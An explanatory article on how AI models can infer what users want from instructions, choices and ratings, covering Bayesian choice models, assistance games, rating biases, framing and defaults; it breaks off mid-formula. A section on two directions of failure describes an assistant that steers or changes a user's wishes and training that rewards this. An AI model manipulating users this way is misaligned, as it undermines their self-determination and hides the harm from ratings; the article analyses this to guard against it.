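# Inferring what a user wants without being misled and without manipulating

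## What it means to infer what someone wants

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they say, choose and rate. Economists have estimated preferences from observed choices since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers took up the same problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields ended up with much the same mathematics. In the largest published application of the method that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

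In nearly every exchange, an AI assistant has to infer what its user wants. The user (the person whose wishes it should infer and serve) types a request, picks one of three drafts or clicks a rating. The assistant has to act on a guess about the wish behind that signal, because the wish itself never appears in the data. Researchers call a person's ranking of outcomes, or the strength of that ranking, a *preference*, and they represent it with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number.

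A small example, adapted from Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, is enough to show most of the difficulties. A shopper stands in front of two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and comes in flashy packaging. The other is cheap and dull-looking and holds more peanuts. The shopper buys the flashy pack. Next week an assistant does the shopping: which pack should it buy? (In the original the shopper notices only the flashy pack. Assume for now that this shopper looked at both.)

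### The standard model

The usual approach treats the purchase as evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

P(wish | choice, choice set) ∝ P(choice | wish, choice set) × P(wish)

P(wish) is the *prior*, the probability the assistant gives a hypothesis about the shopper before seeing any purchase. The *choice set* contains the options the shopper knew about and could have chosen, here the two packs. P(choice | wish, choice set) is the *likelihood*, the probability of this purchase if the hypothesis were true. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the assistant has seen the purchase. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to sum to one.

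Everything of substance sits in the likelihood, because it requires a model of how people turn wishes into choices. The common one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, under which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice | wish, choice set) = exp(β × r(choice)) / Σ exp(β × r(option))

Here r is an option's reward under the hypothesis, and the sum runs over every option in the choice set. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time.

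Suppose an assistant has two hypotheses about a shopper, "likes flashy packs" and "wants value", each with a prior of 0.50. Under either one, the preferred pack is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If β is 2, a shopper who likes flashy packs buys the flashy one with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, and a shopper who wants value buys it by mistake with probability 1 / 8.39 = 0.12. After seeing one purchase of the flashy pack, the assistant multiplies each probability by the prior to get 0.44 and 0.06, then rescales to get 0.88 and 0.12. The probability of "likes flashy packs" has risen from 0.50 to 0.88, so the assistant should buy the flashy pack.

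The answer depends heavily on β and the prior, which nobody observed. With β at 1 the posterior is 0.73, and with β at 5 it is 0.99. If the assistant had started from a prior of 0.20, because most of its users want value, the same purchase at β = 2 would have raised it only to 0.65. A second flashy purchase raises the original 0.88 to 0.98, but only if the shopper's mistakes are independent, because someone who makes the same mistake every week produces the same record as someone with a strong preference.

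It is also unclear what β measures. The formula is the economists' multinomial logit model, and Rawat and Rust point out that economists read the randomness differently. They assume the shopper always picks what is best for her, and that her choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything she cares about (perhaps today's peanuts are a present). On this reading, a surprising purchase reflects a wish the assistant has missed, whereas if the purchase is a slip, the assistant should ignore it. The formula is the same in both cases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know exactly how much each option is worth to her, which real people with limited time and knowledge do not.

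### Beliefs and mistakes

People act on their beliefs, which can be false. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models this. In one of its examples, a person looking for lunch walks a longer route than necessary and ends up at a vegetarian café. A noodle shop in the neighbourhood is shut. The person may have wanted the café and taken the detour to avoid passing a tempting donut shop. Or they may have wanted noodles, not known that the noodle shop was shut, and settled for the café after finding the shop locked. The choice of route may also have just been noise.

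Evans and colleagues handle this by using Bayes' rule to jointly infer a person's reward function, beliefs, noise level and tendency to give in to temptation. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. In the lunch walk example, a strong liking for noodles best explains the route if the person firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, but the route is no evidence about whether they like noodles if they knew it was shut. So the assistant cannot infer what the person wanted without first judging what they believed.

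The researchers then showed the same walk to 40 people, who wrote down explanations for it. The people and the model agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54 percent of the human judges thought so too. This second result is weak support because its margin of error (7 points either way) includes an even split. More fundamentally, the walkers were figures on a grid with no wishes of their own, so the experiments can measure agreement with human judges but not accuracy. Evans and colleagues list a better benchmark among the priorities for further work.

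The same enlargement changes the peanut calculation. The prior for "likes flashy packs" stays at 0.50, but "wants value" is split into 0.40 for a shopper who knows which pack holds more and 0.10 for one who wrongly thinks the flashy pack does. The mistaken shopper buys the flashy pack with probability 0.88, the same as the shopper who enjoys the packaging. After one such purchase, the posteriors are 0.76 for liking flashy packs, 0.08 for the informed value-seeker and 0.15 for the mistaken one. Further flashy-pack purchases push the probability of the informed value-seeker towards zero, but the ratio between the other two stays at five to one, as in the priors, for as long as nothing corrects the shopper's belief. After a year of these purchases, the assistant would assign a probability of about 17 percent to its buying the wrong peanuts.

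### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is simply a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

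Three different accounts of the peanut shopper each predict every purchase perfectly. She may like flashy packs and choose well, she may hate them and reliably choose what she likes least, or she may have no preference and grab the flashy pack out of fixed habit. An assistant that accepted the second account would do the opposite of one that accepted the first. The assistant also can't rule out a large loss by hedging. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever the assistant does, there is still a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

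The paper mainly argues that a preference for simple explanations won't rule out the second and third accounts, silly as they seem. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner together. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to that length, so "likes it and chooses well" and "hates it and chooses badly" are about equally simple. The habit account is among the simplest, since it needs little beyond the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a real person is long because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it appears.

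This last step is a conjecture with supporting arguments, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The measure also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to favour the sensible account. But the minus-sign result requires only that negation takes little code to express, which is hard to dispute.

Their poker example shows that the ambiguity can arise in ordinary situations. Alice holds a very strong hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win because she is trying to charm him, and his confidence makes her think his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is the right move under either one, given the belief Alice holds in each case.

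People still infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. One such assumption is that shoppers do not reliably pick what they like least. No purchase could confirm this, but anyone designing a shopping assistant would assume it.

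More data of the same kind will not replace such assumptions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible users would leave exactly the same records, however long, but want different things. Any procedure that works only from the records must give each answer equally often for both users. Its chances of being right about each user therefore sum to at most one, so for at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

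Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) construct such a pair of users in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their model, a user tries options repeatedly and learns from the results, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. If a brand of peanuts is fresh 40 percent of the time and a shopper mistakes half of the stale packs for fresh, she experiences the brand as fresh 70 percent of the time (0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60). If her other options shift by the same rule, she will buy exactly as an unbiased shopper would if the products really were fresh that often, and no analysis of her purchases can tell the two apart better than chance.

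Deliberate intervention can help reveal some biases, but not all. Suppose the shopper discounts bad news about a brand more heavily the more she already trusts it, which is a form of confirmation bias. An observer can test for this by making the brand fail many times in a row and seeing whether she gives up on it, as an unbiased shopper would. The test can fail when the misperception is fixed rather than dependent on her beliefs, and it is an open question whether passive observation could ever detect the belief-dependent kind. These results come from proofs and simulations in which users follow one particular learning rule. An assistant that applied the test literally would also be deliberately giving its user bad products in order to study her.

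An observer can't determine what people want from their choices alone, even by assuming they are fully rational. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences in value between options, and that many combinations of reward function, beliefs and patience produce the same choices. These combinations predict the same behavior in the setting where the data arose but different behavior in new settings, where an assistant usually has to act. Economists resolve this ambiguity by assuming that people's beliefs match the real odds, or that the reward of one reference option is known. They can also sometimes assume what people want and infer their beliefs instead. Professional tennis servers clearly want to win the game, so one study assumed this and inferred their beliefs about where to serve.

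Watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can also determine their reward function up to a constant, but only with a known model of how the person chooses. Without one, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain no matter how many environments we observe.

Behaviour alone cannot supply the assumption that links it to wishes, so a designer should make that assumption explicit. The designer can then write down the combinations of wish, belief and error that fit the user's record about equally well, and see whether they recommend different actions. If they all recommend the same action, the ambiguity is harmless. If they disagree, observing more of the same behaviour will not settle the question, and the assistant needs a different kind of evidence. The simplest is to ask the user, though this takes some of the user's attention and the answer is also imperfect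 evidence.

### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a formal model in which the assistant acts as well as watches, serving a person's reward function without knowing at the start what that function is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the original definition. The two players are a human and a robot, and a parameter θ determines the human's reward function. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. Both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the human's reward as their payoff. The robot therefore does well only if the human does, though it does not acquire her tastes (it learns that she wants coffee without wanting coffee itself). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a round to three steps: the human sees θ and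 acts, the assistant sees the action but not θ and responds, and both collect the reward.

The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules specify neither goal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a clear preference would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best choice changes when the robot is learning from her, so an assistant that reads every action as a private choice will sometimes misread a person who is trying to help it.

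The game still requires assumptions about people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts it to conversations, with the user's intents written in natural language. It solves the game by first assuming a model of how users with a given intent would talk. The resulting assistance is optimal relative to that model, so if the model is wrong, every problem above returns.

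The original definition also keeps θ constant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it vary from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins, and they prove that there are basic limits on learning to assist when preferences can react to earlier rounds. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed, predefined preferences poorly describe open-ended conversation, where people revise their goals as they go. It proposes keeping a running list of candidate goals, each with a probability. This is more realistic, but it doesn't establish whether a user revised her goal because she thought again or because the assistant talked her into it.

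### Two directions of failure

An assistant can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can misread the user, as when it buys flashy packs for someone who was just wrong about the contents. Or it can change the user, so that she comes to choose, or even want, something she would not have wanted otherwise.

The two are easy to confuse because they can leave the same record. Suppose the assistant puts the flashy pack at the top of the screen with an enthusiastic description, and the shopper buys it. The formula returns 0.88, just as it did when she reached for the pack unprompted, because it doesn't account for the assistant's influence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same loop in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative ads and then concludes from the sales that they really like the product. In their terms, three explanations fit the purchase. The shopper may still be choosing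 rationally, but with a different reward function. The assistant may have overridden her judgment and, by coincidence, steered her towards what she now wants. Or it may have overridden her judgment without changing her reward function, so that she bought something she does not want.

They propose to call an action an override when it puts a person in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly. This definition captures the intuition about manipulative ads, but it assumes that somebody already knows the reward function. It is also too broad, because merely failing to make a person perfectly rational would count as an override. They concede that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination.

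If the assistant misreads a user, she gets the wrong peanuts and can complain. But if it changes what she wants, she may be perfectly satisfied, so complaints and ratings will not reveal the problem. Training that rewards sales or ratings may even reinforce this behavior. Detecting the change requires some evidence of what she wanted before the assistant got involved.

The designer must therefore first guard against misreading the user. This means choosing which evidence to rely on, correcting for wording and defaults, working out which options the person had, checking the assumptions in a request or a summary of it, and allowing for people who shape their signals on purpose. The assistant then has to act, often by choosing for the user among options that someone else has arranged. For this, the designer needs a way to tell advice from manipulation, a training objective that does not reward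 changing the user, and a way of asking questions and presenting options that does not steer the answer.

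## Choosing the evidence and allowing for wording and defaults

An assistant can learn about a user from her instructions, her choices and her ratings of its answers. Instructions leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. She may get a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Choices reflect such unspoken wishes, but also the chooser's mistakes. Ratings are easy to collect in bulk, but they depend partly on features of an answer that nobody asked about.

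### Instructions against choices

Ellis and Huang measured how well people convey their wishes through instructions and through choices. In their study, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still visible, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They had a reason to write good instructions, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had picked for them. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, received the 13 choices, and another copy received the written instructions. Each copy then predicted that person's choices in 13 new pairs.

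The copy given the choices predicted 74 percent of the new decisions correctly, and the copy given the instructions predicted 71 percent. A copy given no information about the person got 65 percent, so the instructions added about 6 points and the choices about 9. The difference between the two is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question out of 13.

The more useful result is that the model did as well with only two of a subject's choices as with her written instructions, provided the choices came from the harder pairs. With two choices from the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, it reached only 68 percent. The standard model predicts this, because a choice moves the posterior only if the competing hypotheses give it different probabilities, and almost everyone takes the plainly better lottery.

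Some of the informative pairs tested for a well-known inconsistency. A subject chooses between a sure prize and an 80 percent chance of a larger one and, in another pair, between a 25 percent chance of the first prize and a 20 percent chance of the larger one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so someone who weighs each prize by its probability should choose the same prize both times, but many people switch. Subjects who showed more reversals of this general kind were harder to predict from either source, but each additional reversal was associated with a loss of 4.1 points for instructions and only 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complex and harder to put into words.

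The problem was what the subjects wrote, since a written description could carry the information. When Claude wrote a description of each subject from their 13 choices, an agent using that description predicted 73 percent of the subject's new decisions. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did no better than the subjects' own, so the improvement depends on which model writes the description.

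Subjects could not tell which kind of evidence worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46 percent of subjects and instructions for 28 percent, while the rest were tied. When subjects had to provide only one, 56 percent of those who weren't tied picked the better one, which is not statistically different from chance. A designer therefore can't rely on users to pick the better kind of evidence.

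The experiment tests each kind of evidence by how well it predicts later choices of the same sort. This favours past choices, because they contain habits and errors that will recur. The mistaken peanut shopper's purchases are easy to predict from her earlier ones, but an assistant would serve her better by following her instruction to get the most peanuts for the money. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that stated and chosen preferences can differ, for example when someone gives in to short-term temptation, and that the person's true preference may then be unclear. The result is therefore better evidence that choices predict behaviour than that users want an assistant to follow them.

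A model will follow some rule when evidence conflicts, even if the designer doesn't write one. When the models had both kinds of evidence and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time.

### What ratings reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first scored how much several qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative, mattered to them in an AI answer. The paper analyses seven of these qualities. Participants then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, so the researchers could compare answers to the same request.

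Length, which the survey never mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, holding the other measured features and the model constant. Lists and headings went with 1.93 more points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. People's stated priorities were little help in predicting these patterns. The researchers had built a text measure for each of the seven qualities, such as a count of caution phrases for safety. People who cared more about a quality gave its text measure only 0.09 points more weight on average (standard error 0.08), which is indistinguishable from zero.

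Chen and colleagues also measured each quality by how strongly *other* participants saw it in each model's answers, and on this measure people's stated priorities did line up with their ratings. People who said they cared about factual answers tended to favour models that others found factual. Their priorities were real but too general to settle length or layout, so an assistant can't tell from a user profile entry such as "values factual answers" whether to write one paragraph or five.

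Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and this held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. The rules used to search the written feedback for such requests missed most of them, particularly indirect ones, so this result is based on the explicit ones.

Ratings were also a slow way to learn about one person. A model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of new answers correctly 65.8 percent of the time. The most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the whole population raised it by 1.11. People differed stably in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations per person was far too few to estimate anyone's taste reliably. Estimates of a person's feature weights from two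 random halves of their conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. These were short sessions with models that are now old, and a longer history could do better.

The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. In both, specific evidence worked better than general evidence, whether it came from what people said or what they did. The statement "Shorter, please" and the act of choosing between two closely matched lotteries both narrow down what the assistant should do next. A designer who can take up only a little of the user's attention should use it on a few close comparisons and on direct questions about visible features. Asking users to explain a past choice is less reliable, because people readily give reasons for choices they never made.

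### Whether there is a preference to find

All of this assumes that the user has a preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*.

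A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are in view. A classic sign is that people choose A over B but rate B higher. A *measurement artefact* comes from faulty measurement, such as a scale that the person misread. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating the two differently, and illustrate both phenomena with cases from PRISM in which one person rated exactly the same answer more than once.

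| Kind of answer | Case from PRISM | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting, got 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask a better question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Repair the form or screen the raters |
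| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political judgment got 63 and 85 | Use it, allowing for disagreement |

To tell these apart, they test whether a person's answers stay the same when they should. The tests repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different items about the same value. On a 100-point scale, the score for rewording can be

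consistency = (pairs of ratings no more than 15 points apart) / (all pairs of ratings)

Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences. None of the tests will show when people understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent, but averaging their ratings mixes answers to two different questions.

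In PRISM the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. Since they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't tell us how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The labels also rest on the researchers' own judgment of the content. (They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.)

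The researchers tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. It contained three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 70.8 percent of the 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7 percent they were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. This evidence is limited because there were only three pairs and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent.

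*Position* claims that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. But the 13 points are actually the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the average by only about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. According to an appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half, so keeping either half changes some verdicts.

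The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as harm to children, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates the whole theme as very harmful. So the finding that consistent raters are stricter doesn't show that their stricter verdicts are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering on this measure produces better reward models.

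Part of the argument holds despite these doubts. The less consistent raters were systematically more lenient. Because their errors leaned in one direction, the usual defence of noisy ratings, that errors cancel out in large numbers, does not apply. The researchers also could not use demographics, politics or psychological measures to predict who would be inconsistent, so a designer has to check the answers directly.

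An assistant serving one user faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it shows her two nearly identical drafts and she clicks one because she has to click something. In the Boltzmann formula this is a choice with β at 0, so the posterior should equal the prior. An assistant that uses its usual β will build up a detailed profile of tastes she doesn't have. A "no preference" button is an easy way to reduce this error.

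### Framing as error and framing as information

A *frame* is the way a question or option is worded or laid out, with its content held fixed. People rate minced beef more favourably when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". According to *Framing Effects*, an overview of the research, psychologists commonly treat such results as evidence that human decisions are incoherent. On this account, people make an error when the pleasant word "lean" shifts their judgment away from what they would otherwise think.

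Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this conclusion needs a stronger premise than people usually notice. The two labels are logically equivalent, because each is true exactly when the other is, but a speaker's choice between them can still be informative. Sher and McKenzie call two frames *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. If she can infer something relevant, answering differently may be reasonable. For beef, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty.

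The two accounts lead an assistant to treat the same answer differently. Suppose a user says yes to "75% lean" mince and, a week later, no to "25% fat" mince.

If the wording caused an error, the assistant should try to remove its effect. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a choice function by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, in which an option's value is the sum of its value apart from any context, an effect of the background, and an effect of the other options available. To estimate the first term, the assistant can ask the question with both wordings and average the answers, or give both figures in one sentence so that neither dominates. Models of this kind can fit almost any framing effect if the modeller chooses suitable frames and reward functions, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the assistant has isolated the right term.

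If the wording carried information, averaging the user's answers is a mistake. Her wish stayed the same but her belief about the meat changed, so each answer was sensible given what she had just inferred. The assistant should check whether her inference was true. If most mince in the shop is 90 percent lean, the description "75% lean" misled her, and her yes is poor evidence that she wants this pack. The assistant should then tell her how lean most packs are and ask again.

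This also gives a rough way to tell the accounts apart. If the difference between wordings disappears once the user knows how the option compares with others, she was probably inferring something from the wording; if it remains, the wording is affecting her choice directly. There is little direct evidence for this test. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students who had read at most one card of background information showed a 19-point difference between gain and loss wordings, while those who had read more showed no clear difference. But the students chose how much to read, so the reading itself may not explain the result.

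The information account also holds only if the speaker chooses words candidly. *Playing with words* (2021) reports experiments in which people could choose the wording of someone else's decision about how much money to give them. They chose the word "steal" more often than chance. Those who did so knew it was likely to earn them more, and would not have chosen it if they had been dividing the money themselves. A frame chosen this way mostly carries information about what the speaker stands to gain. An assistant that reads a merchant's label as honest advice would steer the user toward what benefits the merchant.

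The assistant often words the options that a user chooses between. If it describes one draft as "concise" and another as "brief and incomplete", a user can reasonably infer which one it thinks is better. Her choice then partly reflects the assistant's opinion, so counting it as independent evidence of her taste would be circular.

### Defaults

A *default* is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses. People tend to stay with it. One explanation is that a default, like wording, conveys information, and people who stay with it may be taking it as advice. *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing policymakers tended to pick the default that matched their own view, and those willing to donate organs more often made donation the default. Other participants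 took a donation default as a sign that the policymakers thought people ought to be donors.

People can infer advice even when no default is set. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication and extension with 602 Americans, added a condition in which the policymakers set no default. Participants still drew conclusions about what the policymakers thought. They also saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. An assistant that leaves a box unticked probably gives a weaker hint than one that ticks it, but it may still give one.

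Advice is only one reason people keep defaults. *Default pull* lists others. The user may not have noticed that there was a choice, giving up the default may feel like a loss, or switching may take too much time or money. What the assistant can learn depends on the reason. If the user never noticed the choice, keeping the default reveals nothing about her wishes. If switching takes ten minutes, keeping the default reveals that she doesn't think the difference is worth ten minutes. If she took the default as a recommendation, keeping it mostly reveals that she trusted whoever set it.

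In the peanut example without a default, one purchase of the flashy pack raised the probability that the shopper likes flashy packs from 0.50 to 0.88. Now suppose an online shop preselects the flashy pack, half of all shoppers accept whatever is preselected regardless of taste, and the other half choose as before. A shopper who likes flashy packs then buys one with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.94, and a shopper who wants value buys one with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.56. After a purchase, the probability that the shopper likes flashy packs is only 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.56) = 0.63, so the default removes most of the evidence the purchase would otherwise provide.

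If the shopper instead switches to the dull pack, the inattentive half drops out of the calculation, because inattentive shoppers never switch. The probability of switching is 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06 for someone who likes flashy packs and 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 for someone who wants value, so the posterior for "wants value" is the full 0.88. An assistant should therefore give much more weight to departures from a default than to acceptances. To do this, it has to record the default, which an ordinary purchase history leaves out.

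A default is harder to correct for when the shopper reads it as advice. If the shopper wants value and takes the preselection to mean that the flashy pack is the better deal, further purchases will not reveal the misunderstanding. The assistant has to ask who set the default and why, though sometimes there was no reason. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes experiments in which Margaret Neale and three colleagues tested the assumption that people trying to influence others use defaults and found it wrong. Some defaults are whatever the software shipped with, and nobody meant them as advice.

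*Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, offers one partial explanation for both kinds of effect. Somebody usually chooses the frame or default, and tends to do so in a way that conveys relevant information. For a designer, allowing for wording and defaults therefore includes recording who chose them, because the same ticked box is stronger evidence of what the user wants when whoever chose them had no stake in the answer.

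### Changing the question to suit the model

The methods so far adjust how the assistant interprets a person's answers, but it is also possible to influence how the person answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get people to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do.

In one experiment, subjects watched pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and judged which was better. In a typical version, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare the points collected along each path, which researchers call the *partial return*. People might instead compare *regret*, meaning how far each path falls short of the best possible play.

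The two assumptions can disagree about the same answer. Suppose path A makes two moves, picks up a coin and ends as far from the goal as it began. Path B makes two moves straight towards the goal. A has collected −1 point and B −2, so under partial return the probability of preferring A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(−1 − (−2)))) = 0.73

Ranking by regret reverses the order. B has played perfectly, so its regret is 0. A will finish one point behind even with perfect play from here on, so its regret is 1. The probability of preferring A is therefore 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. If a person prefers B, an algorithm that assumes partial return will tend to draw the wrong conclusion about what coins and moves are worth to her.

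The researchers tried three ways of closing this gap. They showed some subjects the partial return or the regret of each path, with about 40 people in each group, and both displays shifted answers towards the matching model. This was a proof of concept, since the displays require knowing the reward function in advance. They then trained people to use one of the two measures, with 10 per group, and both kinds of training also shifted answers towards the matching model. When the trained subjects moved on to a different game, the partial-return training still worked but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect the subjects were tired, because regret is laborious to calculate.

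The easiest method was to change the question. Each group of nine people saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers slightly towards partial return, and the one about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers wrote a question to move answers towards a third model, based on the change in a player's expected score. It significantly shifted them towards regret instead. With groups this small, the individual results are uncertain, but the last one is a warning that a designer can't tell what a wording will do by reading it.

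Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, because they had taught everyone the same table of points. The table also let them check whether an algorithm trained on the new answers learned to play well by the original points. In most conditions, it did so more often than one trained on ordinary answers. The exception was training people to use partial return, which made their answers fit the partial-return model much better but produced reward functions that performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a better fit to the assumed model need not mean a better estimate of what someone wants.

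A real user has no table of points. If an assistant asked its peanut shopper, "Which pack gives you more for your money?", her answers would fit a value-for-money model almost perfectly. But they would not show whether she wants value for money, because the question replaced her criterion with the designer's.

Rewording a question improves measurement when the original was ambiguous and the new version picks out a meaning that the user recognises as the one that matters to her. "Which path do you prefer?" may well be ambiguous, since people could be judging the outcome or the driving. No wording is perfectly neutral, but rewording becomes steering when the designer tells people what to care about in the new question, or chooses the wording because it makes the data easier to model. The model fits the answers better in both cases, so fit can't be used to tell them apart.

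Evidence that the question did not influence can help a designer judge a new wording. The designer can collect answers under the old and new wordings from separate groups, fit a model to each set, and see which model better predicts what people later choose without training or prompting. Ellis and Huang similarly scored predictions against later choices without telling subjects that these would serve as the benchmark. If the new wording improves the fit but not the prediction, it has probably only taught people to give convenient answers. It is also worth describing the inferred preference to the user and asking whether she agrees with it, since a model can accurately predict a habit she would rather lose.

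### Asking the same thing in two wordings

A simple check for much of this is to ask equivalent questions in two wordings and discount the answers that flip. The standard model shows why. Suppose that some share *s* of answers just follow the wording, whatever the person wants, and that the rest are Boltzmann-rational with the usual 0.88 and 0.12. One wording leans towards yes and the other towards no. A user who wants the option says yes to the first and no to the second with probability

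s + (1 − s) × 0.88 × 0.12

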